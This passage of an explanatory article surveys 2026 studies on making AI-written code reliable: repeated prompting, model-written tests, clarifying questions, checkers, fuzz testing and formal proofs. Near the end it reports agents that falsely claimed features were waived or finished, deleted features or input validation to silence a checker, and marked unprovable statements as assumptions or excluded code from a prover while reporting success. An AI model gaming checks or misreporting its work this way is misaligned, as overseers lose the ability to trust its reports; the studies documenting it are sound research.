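The starting point can't be the whole explanation, though. If GPT-4o had damaged secure code in only 2% of rounds, the 100 rounds with security prompts would have produced about two setbacks, but Shukla and colleagues found 38 vulnerabilities. Their checks were also more thorough, combining several tools with a manual review, and their samples did more delicate work than the average programming task.

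The prompts in the ten-round experiments resembled open requests. They gave the model a goal, such as better security, and left it to work out what was wrong. The prompts from Datta and colleagues were closer to bug reports, because they told the model which weakness the detector had found.

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five coding assistants each built a website login from four increasingly specific prompts. One check was whether the site locks an account after repeated failed logins, to prevent endless password guessing. With the basic request, none of the five sites did. One did when the prompt included the word "secure", and four did when it included a list of rules from the US standards agency NIST that mentioned limiting failed attempts.

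The researchers then gave the assistants the same list again and asked them to mark which rules their code met, partly met or missed, and to fix any it didn't fully meet. Afterward, all five sites locked accounts. Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting is essential. But on this feature, the list accounted for three of the five improvements and the second round for one. The study also included only one program for each combination, so small differences between the steps may be luck.

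Specific feedback also makes repeated attempts useful for ordinary bugs. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models retried 32 problems that models often failed, receiving error messages and details of the failed tests after each attempt. All four solved more problems than they had with a single attempt.

Datta and colleagues used the same detector to advise the models and to grade them. A model could therefore raise its score by removing the patterns the detector recognizes, even if the program became no safer. Nobody ran the programs, so a revision that deleted an insecure feature altogether would also have counted as a success.

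In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran a loop of this kind, using reports from code-scanning tools, on Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models. For Opus 5.5, the share of programs in which such tools found at least one security problem fell from 42.7% to 13.8%. Kadam also used BaxBench, which runs complete web back ends and attacks them. The share of programs that worked and withstood the attacks rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%, which is within the margin of error. The three open-weight models gained between 4 and 6 points on the same test. The gains that Datta and colleagues reported are therefore probably real, but smaller than the detector makes them look.

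The models that improved their code had at most 34 billion parameters and were probably no more skilled than GPT-4o, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o made its code worse. No experiment has varied the starting code, the feedback and the model one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The feedback seems to be the most important difference, because Singh and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and the assistants the same.

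*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, August 2026) has a design somewhere in between. It tests whether the findings of Shukla and colleagues hold for Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers and their settings. Two models wrote configurations, and after each attempt a checking program listed the security rules that the configuration broke. The models had up to five rounds to repair each configuration. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, the configuration broke at least one rule that it had followed in an earlier attempt.

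Most of these setbacks were ambiguous, because a rule can apply to several parts of a configuration and fail in only one of them. When the researchers counted only rules that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the share was 3.3%. Rounds with a setback changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds, usually because the model had reorganized the configuration while fixing something else. The model repaired about 37% of the setbacks in a later round, mostly the next one. So when the model had a checker's report to work from, repeated rounds did much more good than harm.

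Agyekum and Santos published in 2026 but used models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. No published study appears to have repeated ten rounds of "improve this" on secure code with models released in 2026.

### Another round or another draft

The nearest test on recent models is Kadam's. One of the techniques he compared was Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its own code and then rewrites it, much as it would after an open request. Most earlier studies had set several rounds of refinement against a single draft, which gives refinement more computing time. Kadam allowed every technique four calls to the model. As a rival, he had the model write several separate drafts and let a program choose one, mainly by running scanning tools on them. The table gives the percentage of BaxBench programs that worked and withstood the attacks:

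| Model | One draft | Self-Refine | Best of several drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| gpt-oss | 26.4 | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.0 | 35.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 |

Self-Refine scored slightly higher than a single draft on all four models, but never by more than the margin of error. Choosing among fresh drafts scored higher than Self-Refine on every model, and the difference was clear on gpt-oss and Gemma 4 31B.

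Refinement could also lead a strong model to solve fewer tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real projects, Opus 5.5's solve rate was about 7 to 9 points lower with Self-Refine than with a single attempt, and it fell by a similar amount with three other techniques. The margin of error was 6.7 points, so the loss is only just distinguishable from chance. On recent programming-contest problems, Kadam found no significant difference for any technique or model. The DeepSWE result resembles the one in Foresight-SWE, where self-review lowered the resolve rate most for the stronger models.

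For a short function, a developer can copy this approach by asking for three versions in separate conversations and running the same unusual inputs through all of them. If two versions return null for an empty list and one returns NaN, the developer has found an edge case without thinking of it. The method is less practical for a large change, where comparing three versions could take longer than reviewing one carefully. It also can't reveal an edge case that all three versions miss.

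### When to stop

The useful part of repetition comes early, as long as each round brings new feedback. The table shows the average result after each round in the two experiments that gave the models a checker's findings:

| Round | Programs without flagged weaknesses (Datta and colleagues) | Security checks passed (Agyekum and Santos) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 74.7% |
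| 2 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| 4 | | 83.4% |
| 5 | | 82.6% |

The gains shrink partly because the easy repairs come first. In the experiment by Datta and colleagues, the first round reduced the number of insecure programs by about a fifth, while the third reduced the remaining number by only about a twentieth. At the end, the detector still flagged a fifth of the models' programs, even though it had identified the weakness each time.

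The small drop in the fifth round of the Terraform experiment is less meaningful than it looks. Configurations left the experiment once they passed every check, so the fifth-round average covers only the 1,029 configurations that had not yet passed. Agyekum and Santos still recommend stopping after three rounds, because the fourth added only 0.3 points. Shukla and colleagues also suggest at most three rounds before a person reviews the code, because vulnerabilities accumulated in later rounds.

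With a fixed number of rounds, the model still has to revise code that is already correct. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested this with very small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. When the models had to revise every program, including the correct ones, almost every round broke more solutions than it repaired. In one pairing of models, the net loss was 6 problems in the first round, 7 in the second and 22 in the third. When the loop stopped for programs that already worked, further rounds increased the number of problems solved.

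For security, Datta and colleagues recommend a similar rule of running one round for every program, continuing only with those that the detector still flags, and stopping when new faults become about as common as repairs. A developer who keeps typing "improve this" has no detector, and whether the agent keeps editing is a poor guide to whether the code still needs work, since the agents in the refactoring experiment went on editing in 85% of the turns.

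## When the model's own tests share its mistake

A developer with no outside way to detect mistakes can ask the model to write tests for the edge cases and run them. A test runs the code, so its result doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the code. But the model still chooses the inputs and expected results. If it wrote the averaging function assuming that every product has ratings, its tests will probably use lists with ratings. If it includes an empty list but treats 0 as the correct average, the test will check for 0 and pass.

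In the *BOBA* experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had coding agents work through chains of 20 requests, using ten models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents submitted their code for a request once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Nobody told the agents about their mistakes, so they built on the faulty code in the next request. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

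### Tests written after the code

A model that has just written a function still has it in context when it writes the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) measured how much this matters in five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing, gave some wrong results, and failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they then picked the program that failed the fewest tests.

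Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code existed. Prompting the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had selected faults that are hard to expose, so the gap between them is the more useful result. A developer can easily have the model write tests without the code in context, either by asking for the tests first or by opening a new conversation and pasting in only the task description.

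### One false sentence

Working from the description protects the tests from mistakes in the code, but the description can be wrong too. In October 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, tested what happens when the code and the tests both start from the same false statement. For each programming task, the experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers added one sentence to the description. In two of the three benchmarks, it stated that "the input sequence is guaranteed to already be sorted in non-decreasing order". In the third, it stated that no input had a size above 100.
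2. A model wrote 64 programs from the altered description.
3. A model with the same altered description wrote tests.
4. A selector ran all 64 programs on those tests and chose the one that passed the largest share, taking the earliest if several tied.
5. The benchmark's original hidden tests, which the false sentence did not change, judged the chosen program.

They repeated the procedure with the original description, and with a true but irrelevant sentence in place of the false one, to check that any effect didn't come simply from adding words.

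A fair objection to this design is that the hidden tests penalize models for relying on what they were told. Under the contract approach, the false sentence is a precondition, so a program that works only on sorted lists is correct by the description the model received. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how careless models are on their own, but it is well suited to measuring what happens when a developer writes a mistaken belief about the data into the request and then counts on the model's tests to reveal the problem.

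### The shortcut and the test that misses it

One of the tasks asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. In a sorted list, the two closest numbers are always neighbors, so a program that trusts the false sentence can skip all the other pairs:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for a, b in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]):
        if abs(b - a) < threshold:
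            return True
    return False
```

With the numbers 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0 and a threshold of 0.5, this program correctly returns true. If the same numbers are in the order 1.0, 5.0, 1.2, the neighbors are 4.0 and 3.8 apart and the program returns false, although 1.0 and 1.2 are still within 0.5 of each other.

A model that also trusts the sentence when it writes the tests will tend to write one like this:

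```python
assert has_close_elements([1.0, 1.2, 5.0], 0.5) == True
```

The shortcut and a program that compares every pair both pass. If all the tests are of this kind, the two programs tie and the selector picks whichever came first. A test with the second ordering would break the tie.

The program above is only an illustration, but He and colleagues traced a real failure on another task. The function had to decide whether two lists could swap numbers so that the first would contain only even ones. The chosen program assumed that every number after the first even one in the second list was also even. A correct program that checked each number was among the 64, but it scored lower on the model's tests, so at least one of those tests probably had a wrong expected answer. Sorting doesn't justify the assumption, since the numbers after 2 in the sorted list 2, 3, 5 are odd. The false sentence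 seems to have led the model to make a careless assumption that went beyond what the sentence stated.

### How much the false sentence cost

To see whether the tests challenged the false sentence, the researchers counted how many of the test lists were unsorted. The table shows the percentages for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests:

| Model | Original description | Irrelevant sentence | False sentence |
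|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 43.6 | 43.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8 | 42.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 40.6 | 41.8 | 21.8 |

Tests that could contradict the sentence became 9.6 to 18.9 points less common, and the largest model's tests changed the most. Some unsorted lists remained in every case, so the models didn't follow the sentence completely.

The first program a model wrote was correct less often than with the original description in all eleven pairings of model and benchmark, by 5.2 to 16.3 percentage points. Even when the best of 64 programs was chosen, the chosen program was correct 4.4 to 13.8 points less often.

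Qwen 32B had the largest drop, from 85.8% to 72.0% on HumanEval+. For 6.5 of the 13.8 points, the false sentence left no correct program among the 64, so better tests could not have helped. For the other 7.3 points, the pool contained a correct program, but the tests led the selector to a wrong one. The split varies a lot. Qwen 7B lost 5.0 points on the same benchmark, only 0.4 of them from bad selection. Over all eleven pairings, the average loss was 8.4 points, about half of it from selection.

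### Separating the test-writer from the mistake

In a further experiment, the researchers kept 64 programs per task that Qwen 7B had written from a description containing the false sentence, and removed the sentence only from the test-writer's description. The share of tasks in which the selector passed over a correct program fell by 2.9 percentage points when Qwen 7B wrote the tests, 4.3 points when GPT-4o mini wrote them, and 7.9 points when Qwen 32B wrote them.

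Developers can't copy this directly, because anyone who knew the sentence was false would delete it. The nearest equivalent is to give the test-writer the task without any assurances about what the input will look like. Some of the resulting tests will cover inputs that never occur, and the developer will have to discard them.

Asking for more tests barely helped. With Qwen 7B on HumanEval+, increasing the tests per task from 5 to 30 did not change the share of recoverable wrong choices. The extra tests came from the same description and missed the same inputs.

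GPT-4o mini did better as an auditor. It read the description without the false sentence, along with one candidate program, and rated how far the program relied on properties the task didn't require, such as order or uniqueness, without writing any tests. Combining its ratings with the test scores raised the success rate of the chosen program from 77.0% to 81.8%, and repeating the audit from several angles raised it to 82.4%. A perfect selector would have reached 89.9% on the original 64 programs. The percentages fit a set of 148 tasks, so the gain would be seven or eight more correct programs.

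Not all of that gain comes from the auditor's independence. The researchers used the auditor only on tasks that a statistical predictor had flagged as risky, and they added new programs to the pool, written under an instruction not to rely on convenient assumptions. Using the original tests to choose from this larger pool gained 0.7 points. A rule that preferred the new programs whenever the scores were close gained 4.1 points with no auditor. An auditor that had read the false sentence still gained 3.4 points. Asking what a program relies on that the task doesn't require, instead of whether it passes the tests, therefore appears to have mattered more than removing the false sentence from the description. On the third benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the auditor gained 0 to 1.4 points.

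The researchers tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and GPT-4o mini, none of them newer than 2024. A current model might question a suspicious guarantee or test it anyway. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since the selector made more recoverable mistakes with the false sentence than without it at every Qwen size tested.

### Bugs that need domain knowledge

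Nothing can protect a test-writer from a mistake when the missing fact appears nowhere in the task or the code. Zietsman looked at this case in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) by planting bugs and asking models to review the code. Each set had five Python functions with one bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times without being told what it should do.

The first set contained textbook boundary bugs, including a page-numbering function that was off by one, a binary search that stopped at the wrong point and a leap-year function that got the century rule wrong. Claude found the bug in all 25 reviews. A developer who asks a good model about empty lists and off-by-one errors can therefore expect a useful answer.

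The bugs in the second set were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade:

| Planted bug | Reviews that found it |
|---|---|
| An insurance premium is divided over a fixed 365 days, not the actual number | 5 of 5 |
| One flat tax rate applies to all income, not a rate for each bracket | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft maintenance falls due when flight hours and cycles both reach their limits, not when either does | 5 of 5 |
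| A staff share pool is calculated on a company's value after an investment, not before | 4 of 5 |
| Interest rates between two known points follow a straight line, not a logarithmic one | 0 of 5 |

The first three left traces in the code. For example, a bare 365 looks suspicious to most programmers, even if they know nothing about insurance.

Interpolation estimates a value between two known ones. Halfway between rates of 2% and 8%, a straight line gives 5%. The market convention for bonds and similar products is log-linear interpolation, which averages the logarithms and gives 4%. (Real rates are rarely this far apart, so the difference is usually smaller.) The function used a straight line, and its code was clean and did what it appeared to do. All five reviews pointed out that it assumed sorted input, a standard concern, and then declared the code correct. If the same model had written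 a test for the halfway point, it would presumably have used 5% as the expected answer.

Zietsman accidentally found a simple fix for this. In a first run of the second set, the short descriptions inside the functions stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with them. Zietsman had to rewrite the descriptions in neutral terms to test what the model knew by itself.

A third set went to four assistants: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews, with large differences between functions:

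- All four found the bug in an electricity bill every time.
- None of them, in 20 reviews, noticed that a medical-records function accepted a code for the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid.
- A flight-planning function had swapped the fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes. Gemini found the swap in all five reviews and the other three never did. Claude stated in every review that the swapped figures were the official rule.

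So a second opinion from another company's model can help, but a developer who doesn't know the rule has no way to tell which model knows it. Small hints in the code also affected what a model found. Amazon Q found a bug involving the start of the gas-trading day in all five reviews, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at it.

These are very small experiments by one author, who chose the bugs to test a theory. They show that detection can be perfect for one kind of bug and absent for another, but they don't estimate how often such bugs occur in ordinary code. Zietsman also wrote executable checks that caught every bug, which isn't surprising, since each check targeted a bug Zietsman had planted.

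### Examples and properties

Developers who ask for tests can also choose the kind. An example-based test pairs one input with one expected result. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates many inputs to try to break the rule. In Python, with the Hypothesis library, the two kinds might look like this for the averaging function:

```python
def test_example():
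    assert average([8, 9, 7]) == 8

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 10), min_size=1))
def test_property(ratings):
    assert min(ratings) <= average(ratings) <= max(ratings)
```

The second test needs no worked-out answers, because it checks that the average lies between the list's smallest and largest numbers. It would also catch the filter that drops zeros, since the average of 0 and 0 would no longer be a number. But `min_size=1` stops the library from generating an empty list, which has no smallest number and would make the check itself fail. Whoever writes the test still has to think of the empty list and decide what the function should return for it.

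In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based and example-based tests for 16 faulty functions. The faults were already in HumanEval's reference solutions. Of the 164 solutions, 21 failed a larger set of tests, and the team left out five of those because the task was ambiguous. The sample prompts include only a function's first line and description, not the faulty code.

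| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Both kinds found the bug | 9 |
| Only the property-based tests found it | 2 |
| Only the example-based tests found it | 2 |
| Neither found it | 3 |

The property-based tests and the example-based tests each caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. The property-based tests caught two bugs that the examples missed. One was a Fibonacci function so inefficient that it timed out on larger inputs. The property-based tests tried inputs up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35. The other was a function that skipped some of the keys in a dictionary, which showed up with randomly generated dictionaries.

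The examples did better than the property-based tests where the model had thought of an odd case, such as a text of two spaces. They also exposed a function that gave the wrong answer for zero and negative numbers. The property-based tests missed that bug because the model had restricted all of them to numbers from 1 upward. As with `min_size=1`, the generator produced thousands of inputs but none of the kind that the model had excluded.

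Neither the examples nor the generated inputs caught a function that failed for one pair of values, 0 and 1, or two that failed only for very large numbers. The examples went no higher than 1,024 and the generated inputs no higher than 1,000. Developers can ask for a wider range, and Tanaka and colleagues recommend stating the minimum and maximum in the request.

The model's tests also contained mistakes. The researchers discarded 48 of the 468 example-based tests, across 12 of the 16 functions, and 7 of the 146 property-based tests. Property-based tests were wrong about half as often, probably because a general rule is easier to get right than the exact output for an unusual input. Developers who ask for tests receive the wrong ones along with the rest. An agent may change working code to pass a wrong test, and *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering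 Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expectations in an agent's tests can redirect its repair.

### When the model asks the developer

The developer often knows the missing fact, so another approach is to have the model ask for it. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) gives the example of a developer who pastes in an unfinished function that should fetch a user's data from an online service. A small model explained in English what the function was for and wrote no code. A version trained to ask questions first asked which fields the function should return and "What should happen if the API call fails?" (An API is the interface through which programs request data from a service.) The second question is a named-case question, like the ones developers ask, but here the model identifies the case and the developer says what should happen.

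The simulated developer answered only the first question, but the final code still handled a failed call, by returning an error message as data. Darji and Lutellier suggest that asking about failed calls may have prompted the extra code. If so, the question led the model to handle the edge case, but the model still chose how to handle it without the developer's input, as it does when nobody tells it what an empty list should return.

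Ten students compared 50 pairs of conversations, where only one conversation in each pair included a clarifying question. They preferred the one with the question for precision and focus in 82% of pairs, and rated its answer more correct in 66% and never less correct. The model had only a billion parameters, another model wrote the developers' replies, and the students judged the code by reading it.

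*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with agents and hidden tests. GPT-4o shortened 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages. Agents worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who answered questions from the full report. Asking questions raised the resolve rate by up to 74% over the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its full-report performance, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

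In that comparison, the agents had to ask. Left alone, they almost never did, even when the report was severely incomplete. The researchers then gave agents a random mix of full and short reports and made asking optional. A neutral instruction told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one told it that questions were critical to success. The table gives the share of short reports on which the agent failed to ask and the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly:

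| Model | Neutral: failed to ask | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 asked more often when it needed to without also asking more often when it didn't. The strong instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. *CONTRA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in other methods. Agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an older method, which writes several programs and asks about where they behave differently, raises many unnecessary ones.

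The most useful questions in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment were specific and concerned how the software should behave. Sonnet 4 explored the project first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, some of which the code could have answered, but gained hardly any more information. This suggests that developers could tell an assistant to "read the code first, then ask me only what you can't find there."

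The models in *Ambig-SWE* date from 2024 and 2025, but asking matters just as much for newer ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before it started to build, but not afterward. The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test:

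| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The first row exaggerates the value of questions about edge cases, because the missing details included how the tests would start the program and what format its output should have. An agent that guessed those wrong would fail however well it handled unusual input. The gap between the second and third rows is more informative. Even when the client answered everything accurately, the agents didn't ask about enough to do as well as they would with a complete description. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67%.

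Li and colleagues also tested the agents on the requirements after the conversation. Depending on the model, the agents still gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Conversely, one agent's explanation left out what a filter should return when nothing matches, but its code handled that case correctly.

All of these experiments use simulated users who have the full requirements. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of user, modeling the users' behavior on real conversations between developers and agents. Asking improved the written requirements and the code that followed. But conversations with vague users took many rounds and yielded little, and users who changed their minds added requirements late. Asking also can't correct a developer who is wrong about the answer. If the developer wrongly believes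 that the list always arrives sorted, they will say yes when the model asks whether it does.

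## Checks that do not depend on the model's opinion

If a developer wrongly tells a model that a list always arrives sorted, the model can repeat the mistake in both its code and its tests. Running the function on the shop's real data would expose the mistake at the first unsorted list, whatever the developer told the model. Other tools search code for rule violations, feed it random input or try to prove that it can't fail. These checks find very different faults, and most need some information from the developer first.

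### Rules the code doesn't reveal

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of them broke a project rule that nobody could infer from the code alone. For example, a data storage module imported code from the web pages, and a new command lacked the test the project requires.

Claude Code worked on each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Alone, it had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. With the checker, it received the location of each violation and a goal for the repair, but no patch. If findings remained, it could make a second attempt. It couldn't compile code or run tests in either setting.

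A scoring program that didn't use the checker then read the final code. It counted a run as repaired if every planted defect was gone and every file the pull request had added, apart from tests, still contained code. If the defects were gone but one of those files was missing or empty, the run counted as "feature removed". Wynter treats that as a failure because the pull request exists to add the feature. For example, deleting the averaging function would remove the NaN but also leave the shop without averages.

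The scorer couldn't detect whether the code still compiled, so Wynter built the repaired versions afterward and looked for features whose code an agent had stripped out while keeping the file. The table counts only repairs that passed this check. The last two columns come from runs in which Wynter switched off CodeAssure's warning that the agent had deleted a newly added file.

| Model | Alone: repaired | Alone: feature removed | With findings: repaired | With findings: feature removed | No deletion warning: repaired | No deletion warning: feature removed |
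|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 10% | 69% | 6% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 25% | 90% | 2% | 70% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 35% | 93% | 0% | 85% | 14% |

For the two larger models, the rates with findings are close to the 91% that agents reached in Foresight-SWE when given a description of the defect. Fable, the largest model, did no better alone than Sonnet and deleted the feature most often. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have given it 80%. Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, at an average cost of $0.17 per change compared with $0.91 for Fable.

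Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. The checker already had each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke, so the experiment measures how much an agent gains when someone has written the rules in a form that a program can check. Nine free tools without those rules, including SonarQube, found only 8 of the 31 defects. Comments from another model, through GitHub Copilot's code review, left Sonnet's rate at 46% and raised Haiku's from 26% to 32%, which could be chance.

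The three models repaired the defect without help in 44 of 45 runs when it was visible in the code, such as a call that still used a renamed function's old name. Results were similar for small programs. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, where every program was faulty, a bare request to fix a Java program succeeded 86% of the time, and supplying the results of failed tests did no better, at 82%.

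### Reports that are incomplete or out of date

One pull request made a setting required in a shared function but left four calls that didn't pass it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of its five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more. Without the checker, Haiku fixed all four calls every time. The larger models avoided this problem by giving the setting a default value, which fixed all four calls at once. A developer who passes a checker's report to a model could add "look for the same problem elsewhere".

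The warning about deleted files also missed code deleted within a file. In two Python pull requests, some agents satisfied a rule about imports by deleting the code that validated the input but kept the file, so the checker reported no violation and no missing file.

On five correct pull requests, the agents working alone changed the code in 66 of 75 runs. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75. The checker may not explain the whole difference, because the instructions also differed. The agents working alone were asked for a general review, while those with the checker were asked only to fix its findings.

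An outdated failure report can do more damage than no report. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a small Qwen model correct programs and permission to leave them unchanged. The model broke 4 of 135 programs when it received an accurate report on the current code, and 34 when it received a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. In one task, the program had to shift each letter of a text by four places. The model had already fixed a version that shifted them by 12, but it restored the 12 when it received the old report again. An agent that reruns its checks after every edit avoids this problem, but a developer who pastes in an hour-old error message may cause it.

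### Ten Linux utilities, written again

Wynter's checker looks for rules that somebody has listed. Fuzz testing needs no list, because it feeds a program large amounts of random input and records whether the program crashes or hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used fuzz testing to compare ten Linux utilities with new versions written by agents. The utilities ranged from `cat`, which prints files, to `make`, which builds software from its source code.

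The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, worked in five stages:

1. They turned the utility's manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests.
2. They designed the program and listed the points on which the manual was unclear, and a person decided those.
3. They wrote the code one feature at a time, running the tests as they went.
4. A fresh agent compared the program with the manual and sent it back if something was missing.
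5. Another fresh agent looked for security flaws, with up to 20 rounds of repair.

The agents could not look at the original programs, run them or use fuzz testing. The researchers then tested both versions in two ways. The older method supplied 4,280 random inputs of up to 100 MB. The newer method used AFL++, a tool that records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps varying the inputs that reach new parts.

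Shafique and colleagues traced each failure to its cause and found 19 causes in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions. No AI version failed in more ways than its human counterpart. Most of the human versions' 15 crashes came from mistakes with memory, pointers or runaway recursion. The AI versions often avoided these mistakes because they were designed differently. The original `make` crashed when a definition kept referring to itself indirectly, while the agents' version limited how deep such references could go. Both crashes in the AI versions came from older libraries that the human versions also used.

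The AI versions had three hangs and the human versions had four, although the paper describes the AI-written code as more likely to hang. Hangs are a larger share of the AI versions' failures only because those versions had fewer failures in total. Two of the three also occurred in the human versions for the same reasons, an enormous calculation in one program and a weakness in a shared library in the other. The agents introduced the third. Their version of `ptx`, which builds an index of words, scanned the same text repeatedly and took about ten minutes on a 100 MB file that the original handled in 15 seconds. The researchers had told the agents to avoid needlessly slow methods.

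The human versions were ordinary releases, while the agents' versions had just been through repeated audits with memory-checking tools. The result supports working with agents this way, but it is weak evidence about code from a single request.

### What a crash test can't see

A program can pass this kind of fuzz test even when it gives a wrong answer. The agents' version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoided one library crash because it never selected a character set. As a result, it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt, whereas the original accepts them but can crash.

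`make` shows the gap most clearly. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written for it and went through more than 20 audits, but when the researchers tried it, it could build little more than a simple C program. They then ran it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, which revealed one missing feature after another and led to about another week of repairs. The agents' version of `less`, a program for reading long files, accepted eleven options and then ignored them. Four audits and a test suite with 1,217 passes out of 1,221 failed to catch this, because some of the tests checked only that the program accepted the option.

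Shafique and colleagues write that code quality depends heavily on the prompts and on how the person directing the work responds. They used the same instructions for all ten programs, so this claim comes from their experience rather than a measurement. The incidents they report do support the part about the person. Agents reported stubs as finished features and skipped other features, falsely claiming that someone had waived them. The researchers advise treating an agent's progress reports as claims to verify. When the manual was ambiguous, a person could run the original utility and decide which behavior the new one should copy, which the agents weren't allowed to do.

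Fuzzing also misses crashes that a model can find by reading the code. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer and an AI system that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 security flaws and the AI system found 45, with an overlap of about 25%. An experiment on older flaws suggested the overlap could be nearer 60%, which would still leave many flaws that only one of the tools can find.

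### What a proof establishes

A proof covers every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that were tried. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, and check it with GNATprove. For each operation that could fail, GNATprove generates a statement that the failure cannot happen and tries to prove it without running the code.

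For the division in the averaging function, GNATprove would try to prove that the number of ratings is never zero. The proof would fail, and GNATprove would report the line, often with an input that would make the number zero, here an empty list. The agent could then add a check or declare a precondition that the list isn't empty. GNATprove would check that precondition at every call to the function in the verified code.

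A proof establishes that code meets its specification, which can be detailed or minimal. For most of Philipp's software, the proofs showed only that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. For a few parts, such as AES encryption, they also showed that the code computes the right result according to a mathematical model. GNATprove proved 49,280 statements in all. Philipp estimates that one encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks of work by a junior developer on a similar one, though this is a single comparison.

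The agents also tried to get around the prover. In one early project, an agent couldn't prove some statements, so it marked them as assumptions, which GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. Philipp banned this in the agent's instructions. The agent later left whole sections of code out of the proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban that completely because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so a person had to keep reading what the agent had excluded.

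### Two fields in the wrong order

SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer securely. The two computers first agree on a shared secret. Each then computes the encryption keys by joining four pieces of data and passing them through a hash function, which turns any data into a scrambled string of fixed length. The standard order is the shared secret, a hash of the opening exchange, a letter identifying the key being computed, and the session's identifier. Philipp's agent put the letter before the hash of the opening exchange.

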